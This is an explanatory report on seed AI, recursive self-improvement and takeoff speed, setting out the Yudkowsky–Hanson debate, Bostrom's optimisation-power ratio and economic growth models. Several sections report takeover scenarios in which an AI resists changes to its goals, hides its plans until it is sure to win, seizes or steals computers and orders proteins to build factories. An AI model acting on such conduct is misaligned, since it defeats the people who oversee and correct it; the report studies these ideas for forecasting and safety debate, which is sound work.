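# Seed AI and hard takeoff: the assumptions that divide views of AI's social impact

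## What seed AI, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff mean

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that programmers build to understand and improve its own design, in the hope that it will start with modest abilities and become far more capable. It would do this through recursive self-improvement, in which more capable AI helps produce still more capable AI, and the process repeats. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff. A hard takeoff is too fast for the rest of society to respond to, and is traditionally said to take minutes to months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, so governments, rival firms and others can react while it is happening.

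These terms matter outside computer science because some writers conclude that if the first self-improving AI quickly becomes far more capable than everything else on Earth, whoever controls it will decide how the future goes, or the AI itself will if nobody controls it. Questions about AI's effect on jobs, elections or the balance of power between states would then matter much less. Other writers also expect very powerful AI but reject this conclusion. Much of their disagreement is over the meaning of the terms, which different people have used in different ways for sixty years.

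### Where the terms came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

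Later writers gave the explosion a duration and claimed that a single machine or a single owner would end up with all the benefit, but neither idea is in his famous passage.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name. According to his list of his shorter writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first discussed the "Singularity" in print in a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. Vinge (1993) gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defining it as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the world stop being useful. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, though apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it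 to unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Only one, a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent by itself, looks like seed AI. The others are large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Several of these would spread the new ability among millions of people from the start.

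*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) shifted the focus to a single system. It is a book-length design study from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its glossary defines seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as a first attempt at one. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, stored as small pieces of code. Some of these rules spliced and mutated other rules, including the ones that did the mutating. For example, one mutation turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many of the new rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it had no general intelligence.

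He said a hard takeoff would take "days or hours" in the glossary and "weeks or hours" in a table earlier in the book, which gave "months or years" for a slow takeoff. He recommended planning for a hard takeoff as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier lorries than anyone expects, and added that he also thought it the most likely outcome. In his default scenario, one seed AI improves itself, reaches advanced nanotechnology, and so gains at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. This scenario combines a fast takeoff with domination by one system, and many readers have since treated the two as one idea.

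The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom's moderate takeoff, such as one lasting eighteen months, is therefore what Yudkowsky called slow.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, added to the confusion when he tried to define a slow takeoff precisely. According to AI Impacts, he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be an unprecedented upheaval for the world economy as a whole. The obvious complaint about the term is the title of one forum post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for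 “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. One suggestion in that discussion is to talk of long and short durations instead.

The length of a takeoff also depends on when it is taken to end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure it from near-human AI and offer two possible end points. One is when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas, and the other is when AI does almost all economically productive work. These could be many years apart. A laboratory might have a system that reaches the first point while most hospitals, farms and building sites go on much as before.

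### How a present-day model gets made

In the popular description, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry repeats, a seed AI recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This fairly describes what Eurisko attempted on a small scale. It also fits the older tradition of research on self-improving software that Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, but it is a poor description of how today's AI improves.

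A current language model is a very long list of numbers. Engineers write a much shorter training program that sets those numbers. The program feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, checks how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Later stages of training reward the model for useful answers or for finishing tasks. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the computing power it uses is called training compute. Running the finished model takes further computing power, called inference compute. Giving a finished model access to its own numbers would not help it much to improve itself, because neither the model nor its makers can yet work out its design from them the way a programmer can from code.

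Researchers mostly improve how models are designed and trained. They propose a change, such as a different network layout or a better way to filter the data, and test it on small models, which uses experimental compute. Most ideas fail, and those that work go into the next large training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the accumulated result as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. One simple measure is the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 every year.

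AI contributes to this process by doing research. A model can write the code for an experiment, read the results, suggest the next change or prepare training data. This work goes into building the model's successor and leaves the model itself unchanged, so no program has to rewrite itself. In what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms and training compute together produce a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms.

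This version of self-improvement can stall in more ways than the older one. The economists list human labour as one possible bottleneck, because AI agents might be able to do most of the research but lack the taste to choose good problems. Compute can also run short, whether for experiments, running the AI researchers or training the next model. So can high-quality data, though researchers disagree about that. If every turn of the loop includes a training run of several weeks, a takeoff within hours is hard to picture, unless the system finds large upgrades that need no retraining.

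### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues could not establish who coined "recursive self-improvement", but they credit Yudkowsky with popularising it and think he plausibly originated it. People now use the phrase in different senses, which two of the paper's co-authors at METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, describe in a research note. Everyone agrees that it refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use it to mean fully autonomous growth, in which AI carries out the whole process of its own improvement.

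In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement includes feedback from a product to its own development that is too small to need planning for. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If Google's staff spend perhaps half a per cent of their working hours searching, the change saves them about 0.05 per cent of their time, and the company's next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for a much stronger condition, the point beyond which a system's own actions, rather than other people's work on it, mainly drive its further improvement.

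Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. AI might take over every research task at a company and still make slower progress each year because the remaining discoveries are harder to find. Or progress might speed up sharply while human researchers keep choosing the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term for each. R&D automatability means that AI can make technical improvements by itself, at least as good as those of human researchers and at equal cost, even if companies still employ the humans. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, so a speed-up that happens only because a company keeps buying more chips doesn't count.

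Some writers reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. No real quantity does that, so the definition describes a family of equations whose growth outpaces every exponential until something outside the equations stops it. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time, and such growth does not meet the definition.

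In the rest of this report, "recursive self-improvement" means only the feedback, however strong it is and however many people still take part in it. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means the stronger claim that progress would keep speeding up with outside inputs held fixed. "Intelligence explosion" means runaway growth of machine ability through self-improvement. The term's mathematical sense is noted where a formal model uses it.

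### Speed and concentration

The definitions above leave open who benefits. A takeoff, whether hard or soft, is local if a single project or system gains nearly all of the advance.

| | One project gains nearly all the advance | Many projects share the advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard takeoff** | One system outruns every rival before anyone can copy it or stop it | Rival firms and states shoot upward together, using similar methods |
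| **Soft takeoff** | One company or state pulls steadily ahead over many years until nobody can catch it | AI spreads through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did |

The bottom left and top right boxes get less attention than they deserve, and invented numbers can illustrate both. If two projects start out equal, but one doubles its capability every two years and the other every three, neither changes dramatically in any given month, yet after thirty years the faster project is 32 times as capable as the slower one. If instead every project doubles its capability every month and the leader is one month ahead, capability grows very quickly, but the leader is never more than twice as capable as its nearest rival.

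Speed does have some effect on concentration. If capability had doubled once a year, the same one-month head start would have given a lead of only about 6 per cent in capability. A fast takeoff widens any existing lead and leaves rivals less time to copy the leader. But whether they can copy it at all depends on other things, such as how secrets leak and who can buy chips.

### The four links in the dominance claim

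The claim that the first self-improving AI would dominate the world needs all of the following to hold.

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. The gains compound, so that progress feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.
3. The gains stay with one project.
4. That project's lead turns into control over everyone else.

Good asserted that a machine could design better machines and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow as the improvements compounded. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not. Even if machines design better machines, progress can fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or the loop runs short of some input. Vinge had imagined the process failing at an earlier stage, because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. In that scenario, performance levels off in the early 2000s, leaving people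 with very powerful computers but no runaway improvement.

Compounding gains can also spread beyond the project that produces them, because employees change jobs, firms publish results or lose them to spies, and several rivals may be running much the same loop at the same time. Even a project that kept its gains would not necessarily control its rivals. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A holder who used it fully could create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top and no effective rival. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI-equipped states, firms or systems keep one another in check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research, from the broad ones on which economic effects depend. A project could be far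 ahead at making AI more efficient and have no comparable lead in manufacturing or war.

Four links multiply. Someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, should put the whole claim at about 24 per cent. (Those are made-up figures, and a believer could reasonably say that very fast compounding pushes the later ones close to certainty.)

The main views differ in which of the four links they accept. Yudkowsky's scenario needs all four, and so does Bostrom's case for taking a single dominant project seriously. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), can grant very fast growth but deny that one project would capture it. People who see a feedback loop already at work inside AI companies hold that the research link is partly true now. They disagree about compounding,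 and believing in the loop doesn't commit them to any view on concentration or control. Those who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies can accept that it is a useful research assistant, but they doubt that its gains compound for long. They doubt even more that a lead in the laboratory becomes power over institutions that take decades to change.

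## The view that one self-improving system would outrun everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this view in a series of blog posts in November and December 2008, many addressed to Hanson. Both men expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky also claimed that one AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability, mostly through its own work, before anyone else caught up. The debaters called this event "foom", after the sound of gas igniting.

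### The 2008 argument

Yudkowsky started from the observation that steady effort can produce sudden jumps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes one way this happens, which he called a cascade: one improvement opens the way to another of a different kind. Farming produced regular trade, traders needed records of debts, and record-keeping turned into writing. Food surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. He guessed that our ancestors went through a cascade in which modelling other minds led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for wit. He admitted that fossils can't confirm this order. If he guessed right, natural selection could have carried one species far ahead of its relatives while working at a constant pace.

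A cycle is a cascade in which the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in such a pile depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. It levels off if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. A pile with a *k* of 0.9994 would have looked almost identical, but its reaction would have levelled off.

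He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. On this view, an AI's progress should jump when it becomes able to do AI theory for itself.

The argument depends mostly on recursion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky illustrated it with an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent interest. If she spends the interest, she still has $100,000 after fifty years, but if she reinvests four-fifths of it, her holding grows by 4 per cent a year and ends up about seven times as large. People reinvest their discoveries in tools, schools and laboratories, but their brains have changed little since before farming, whereas an AI could reinvest its discoveries in its own ability to make more.

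Hanson had asked why this hadn't already happened with Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team invented the mouse as part of a plan to build tools for building better tools. Yudkowsky answered in *Recursion, Magic* (2008) that a computer might make a researcher 10 per cent better at the work that leads to better computers (he thought that generous), but people still had to do nearly all of that work. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the result might have been different. So a mouse differs from a seed AI in how much of the improving process it improves. In a comment collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he called this "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round, and said he gave it most of his attention.

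A program can have access to its own design and still stop improving, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. The first is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and can also be run on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed gives it time to find more savings. The second pass brings the total to 24 per cent, the third to 24.8, and the total never passes 25. The second example is Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, which became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. It still ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat pruning its rules by hand. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight and was searching almost blindly. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion* he added that most AIs would never take off, because a self-improving process can stay stuck indefinitely if its output is flat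 or bounded.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that when improvements feed back into the improver, the process should either peter out or explode, because a steady climb at a pace people can follow would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A reader objected that someone who can't predict the trajectory can't rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that he was predicting only that the process would miss the narrow range of speeds people can follow. He compared this to saying that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, which one can do without knowing the temperature at any particular place.

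That reply only partly answers the objection. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that ordinary compound growth can happen at any rate, and that no particular rate separates fast from slow. The first reader also noted that people make all the improvements at the beginning, so the process starts on a human timescale whatever happens later. To show that improvement would compound too fast for anyone to respond, Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect each round to be short and to produce a large gain.

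### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to supply that reason. He asks how much further improvement an AI would get by using its own thinking to improve itself, and he uses the reactor's *k* as a rough name for the answer.

With *k* well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, if the benefit of an effort grows only with its logarithm, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908. If it adds that gain to its next effort, it gains about 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing. With *k* slightly above 1, AI grows the way the world economy has grown, only faster, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky tentatively attributed this position to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself thought that *k* would be well above 1 and that the gains would come back quickly.

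The second condition matters as much as the first. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them it would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had pushed *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for somebody to build a chip factory resembles the slow pile. An AI that rewrites its own software, or rents or steals existing computers, resembles the fast one, and it has every reason to prefer that route. Similarly, an investment that returned a tenth of a per cent every hour, with everything reinvested, would multiply the stake more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than one that returned a hundredfold once a year.

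In his illustrative scenario, an AI improves its code until it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, uses the proteins they send back to build tiny factories, and uses those factories to make far better computers. In 2001 he had given a definite length for the period before superintelligence, but he now wrote that it "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

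### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky had no self-improving AI to observe, so he looked at the evolution of humans from apes, the one known case of a large rise in general intelligence. He was mainly arguing against the fizzle. If each further gain in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, evolution should have slowed drastically as brains improved. On his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took only 1.8 million. He conceded that these markers are arbitrary and that he judged the trend in tools and skulls by eye.

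Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is cleverer. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky inferred that better brain design had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient bulbs can lead people to use more light. He also inferred that large gains in intelligence don't need exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough to get from chimpanzee to human intelligence. An AI might therefore become much more intelligent on existing computers.

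He admitted that this yields almost no numbers. Most of the difference between people and chimpanzees is probably in brain design, so we can't tell from fossils how much cleverer a larger brain of the same design would be. Difficult childbirth may have limited head size, and Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours.

Evolution is also very inefficient at improving designs. By the standard formulas of population genetics, a new gene that gives its bearers a 3 per cent advantage has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of half a million this takes about 875 generations. Yudkowsky argued that if such a slow process could turn apes into humans without foresight, engineers with foresight should find it easier to produce the same increase in intelligence. An AI that used each gain to look for the next should find it easier still.

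Yudkowsky discussed two objections to this evidence in his own paper. The first is that competition among hominids probably came to depend increasingly on intelligence, so stronger selection in the later period may have hidden a rise in the difficulty of improving brains. He accepted that selection pressure had increased, but replied that mutations with very small benefits rarely spread, which limits how far the returns can have fallen. The second objection is stronger. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from language and from billions of people being able to build on what others learned. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, people have already crossed it, and an AI can't gain the same advantage by crossing it again. Yudkowsky answered that people may be barely over the threshold, since they need years to pass on skills through speech, while an AI could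 copy a finished skill directly. He set out several rounds of replies and didn't claim that they settled the matter.

The evolutionary record is evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence from outside, but it contains no example of a mind improving itself, since *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky knew this, and treated the record as a baseline to which feedback from self-improvement would add. Even if improving intelligence did not get harder for evolution, it may get harder for engineers, who may have used up different easy gains.

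He was also confident because he thought the competition was weak. Most of the world's seven billion people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. Those who do spend years in school, communicate by speech, sleep, and repeat one another's work. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match their effective brainpower.

### Bostrom's ratio

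In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the same question to a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. It can come from the system itself, its makers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance belongs to a family of equations that relate an AI's rate of improvement to its current ability. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this approach as common.

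Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise steeply after the crossover, when the system does most of the work on itself. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around then. A project missing one key idea could leap ahead once it found it. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and many computers might be available for it to run on.

An invented case makes it clear how much depends on the lower half of the ratio. Suppose a system has an ability of 1, supplies optimisation power equal to its ability, gets no outside help and faces a recalcitrance of 10. It then improves by 10 per cent in the first month. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets better. (The last column treats growth as continuous.)

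| Each time ability doubles, recalcitrance... | Monthly growth at ability 1 | At ability 2 | At ability 4 | Months to reach ability 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 10% | 20% | 40% | about 9 |
| stays the same | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 21 |
| doubles | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 70 |
| quadruples | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 315 |

When recalcitrance doubles along with ability, it exactly cancels the growth in optimisation power, and the system adds the same 0.1 every month for ever. So recalcitrance must rise more slowly than optimisation power for the monthly additions to get any larger. A runaway needs more than that. If recalcitrance rises at all in this example, percentage growth falls, and it accelerates only if recalcitrance drops. (A system that could also buy more and more computers would have some slack, because its optimisation power would grow faster than its ability.)

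The ratio also doesn't determine how long a takeoff would take. The steady 10 per cent in the second row would be a hard takeoff if the months were days, and a soft one if they were years. Bostrom's ratio is a good way to state the disagreement, but it contains no evidence about how recalcitrance behaves, and his reasons for expecting it to be low are mostly scenarios that could happen.

### Why the first system's goals would matter most

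People who accept the whole argument draw a stark conclusion about society. Courts, regulators, markets and rival powers all work by reacting to what someone has done, and each needs time and some hold over the offender. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that restraining or punishing AIs was unlikely to succeed in the long run if they could grow fast enough, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the final outcome. If its nearest competitor had been seven days behind, the last and steepest part of the climb could turn those seven days into a gulf. (Whether such a gulf would really give one system control is the subject of a later section.)

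He combined this with three claims about goals. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. Nearly all goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and to prevent changes to its goals. And human values are too complicated to sum up in an instruction like "make people happy". He thought getting them almost right might be worth very little, just as dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to him.

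The second claim about goals explains why later correction may be impossible. The makers of ordinary software can release it, find its faults and fix them. A system that expects its makers to alter its goals has a reason to stop them, and after a hard takeoff it would also be able to. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that such a system would also conceal its plans until it was almost certain to win, so that people might notice nothing until it was too late.

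On this view, a government that focuses on competition law or on sharing out the profits from AI is working on the wrong problem, because what matters is setting the first system's goals before takeoff. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought people could in principle build a system with good goals, though with great difficulty, and that large returns on self-improvement increased both the possible benefit and the possible harm. He suggested that supporters might give a careful project enough money, computers and talented researchers to stay ahead of careless ones.

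Part of this reasoning would apply even if no single system became dominant. Yudkowsky pointed out that many AIs trading improvements with one another could still leave people behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. The AIs' goals would still matter a great deal, but the outcome for people would vary by degree. If one system in a million cared about people, they might get a millionth of what there was to share, whereas with one dominant system they would get everything or nothing.

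### Deep learning as a test

Since about 2012, nearly all progress in AI has come from deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Deep learning's record is evidence against several parts of the view presented in 2008 and 2013, but not against its central claim.

Yudkowsky expected software ideas to matter far more than hardware, and in 2013 he called it pointless to forecast AI from the growth of computing power. Companies then made much of their progress by training larger models on more data with more chips. He was right that algorithms matter, since better ones also contributed heavily, as the 700-fold cut in GPT-2's training time indicates. Among several possibilities, he had also listed that somebody might set off an explosion by putting unprecedented computing power into algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale". Companies built today's systems mainly by adding computing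 power in this way.

The idea that an AI would have privileged access to its own design has held up less well. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to someone with no visual cortex trying to paint a picture pixel by pixel, suggesting that an AI could have a natural feel for code that people lack. Language models learned to program largely from code and explanations that people wrote, and they use human programming languages and tools. They have no special view of their own workings, and they contribute to AI research much as a human colleague would.

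In the 2013 scenario, an AI that could solve protein folding was close to overwhelming power. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many single proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. AlphaFold had no general intelligence and did not train itself, and no takeoff followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because designing new proteins that assemble themselves into working factories is a much harder task. But it does mean that solving protein folding is not a reliable sign that an AI is close to overwhelming power.

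One reason for expecting a single winner has also weakened. Yudkowsky expected one mainly because of the size of the returns, but also, to a lesser degree, because AI projects were so different and incompatible that it would be hard for one to use another's improvements. Leading companies now train broadly similar networks by broadly similar methods. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that Hanson's argument for such convergence, together with the example of open-source chess programs, had already shifted his view somewhat.

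None of this tests the most important prediction, Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving system without outside help would either stall or break through, and that the zone of steady progress between the two could be narrow. Today's systems improve steadily, but people still direct the work and companies keep adding chips. The years of gradual progress do confirm the view of the 2008 reader who said that AI would begin on the human timescale. Governments and rivals have had time to watch it coming, which they would not have had if a small team had stumbled on the right algorithm in private.

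Hanson's expectations about the route look no better. He thought uploaded human brains would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that machine learning advanced much faster than uploading, so Christiano largely took over the case for gradual change.

### What Yudkowsky has changed

By 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than the part of his argument he was surest of, since powerful abilities had arrived before any system had done much to improve itself. He therefore didn't regard this as evidence for the gradualists' view.

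That is partly fair. Anyone who expected broad abilities to arrive only with a self-rewriting program did underestimate the pace. But those abilities came from training runs, which are slow and expensive, and competitors can do similar ones. Hanson expected a lead to stay small under those conditions.

Yudkowsky also separated two claims. One is that a sufficiently capable AI can improve itself the rest of the way to superintelligence. The other is that, before it reaches that point, ability may rise quickly just because people train larger systems for longer. These are different events, though they could happen at nearly the same time. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, wrote in 2022 that he, Yudkowsky or both had probably conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one our ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not.

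He has kept the first claim. In 2013 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would begin somewhere below the level of John von Neumann, his benchmark for human genius, sped up and copied many times. In 2021 he thought that an AI at von Neumann's level could very likely start one if it had high-speed thought, access to its own code and the ability to test altered copies of itself. He was most confident about systems well above that level, and less confident the weaker the system. This version of the claim is harder to refute because it no longer depends on how AI reaches the threshold. That also makes it harder to test, since it makes few predictions about the years before the threshold that a gradualist would dispute.

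Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI as something that companies grow rather than craft, with goals that nobody chose or can inspect, which is nearly the opposite of the carefully designed seed AI of 2001. In 2013 Yudkowsky could still imagine helping a careful project to win. He and Soares now argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt.

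## The view that growth would be fast but shared among many

Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano accept that machines could make the world change faster than it ever has, but they doubt that one project would advance rapidly while the others made no progress. Hanson argues mainly from economic history, Drexler from the way developers divide up their work, and Christiano from the fact that a worse version of a product usually goes on sale before a better one.

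### Hanson's imaginary tool company

Hanson opened the 2008 debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky) with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool. The company has found tools that are unusually good for improving one another, and it uses each generation to build the next. It keeps the main improvements to itself and enters the wider market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. People often use tools to improve other tools, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

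Hanson's real example was Engelbart, who by 1962 had worked out his plan for tools that build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future and seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

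He took the same view of minds. He thought a mind's capability comes mostly from its large stock of facts, methods and tools, which a clever new design doesn't supply. The easiest way to build that stock is to trade with others and copy them, so a project that isolates itself to protect its secrets has to rediscover what everyone else is learning.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, when past wins make the next win easier, or when whoever arrives first can easily seize something valuable. It narrows when firms buy from one another, share standards or leak information. In the distant past, one form of life eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

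Yudkowsky said he agreed with every factor on that list, so the two men differed over which would dominate with AI. He noted that many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. He also asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier occasions when something did take over the world, and said he didn't mean farming or industry.

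The question is fair because Hanson's own history contains precedents for both sides. His case is strong if a self-improving AI would need the outside world as much as a company does, but much weaker if thousands of copies of one AI could produce the small insights themselves and share them instantly, because the copies would then be the large community that Engelbart lacked.

### A world economy that doubles in weeks

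Hanson predicted fast growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so economic historians can estimate output from population. He found that the record looks like a few long periods of steady growth, which he called modes, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Ten years later he repeated the argument with rounder numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

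| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 1998 paper's preferred model | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The last row comes from dividing the industrial doubling time by the factors by which doubling times shrank in earlier transitions. From hunting to farming, for example, the factor was about 250.

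The two figures for industry differ because the preferred model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still only half finished. On that model the economy was doubling every 15 years or so on its way to doubling every 6.3, and industry would overtake the older mode in about 2020. This hasn't gone well for the model. A 6.3-year doubling needs growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, and world growth has stayed near 3 or 4 per cent. The 2008 article has a related problem. It says that growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, but 15 years divided by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year figure instead. (Doubling every three months would still multiply output sixteenfold in a year.)

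There are also very few transitions to generalise from. The output series contains two, and Hanson got a third by comparing early human growth with the growth of animal brains, which is a different quantity. His dates are even less certain. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as the previous two did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put it around 2070. When he refitted the preferred model with data up to 1900 only, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its timing. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, and that wording seems about right.

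He did offer a mechanism for fast growth. Most inventions improve one small part of the economy, and further improvements to that part bring diminishing gains to the whole. Manufacturing made up less than 10 per cent of American output in 2008, so even a huge advance there would have had a limited effect. Labour is different because wages accounted for about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, factories could build machine workers far faster than people can raise and educate a child, and the cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger computer industry with more users would also find improvements faster.

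In the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson stressed that this forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming cleverer at any particular rate. Growth could explode with machines that were merely as good as people. The economics would be much the same for the uploaded brains he expected and for any other cheap substitute for human labour. Many firms could make and own these workers, which is why he saw no need for a single winner. (Shared among many owners does not mean shared equally, and people with nothing to sell but their labour could do badly.)

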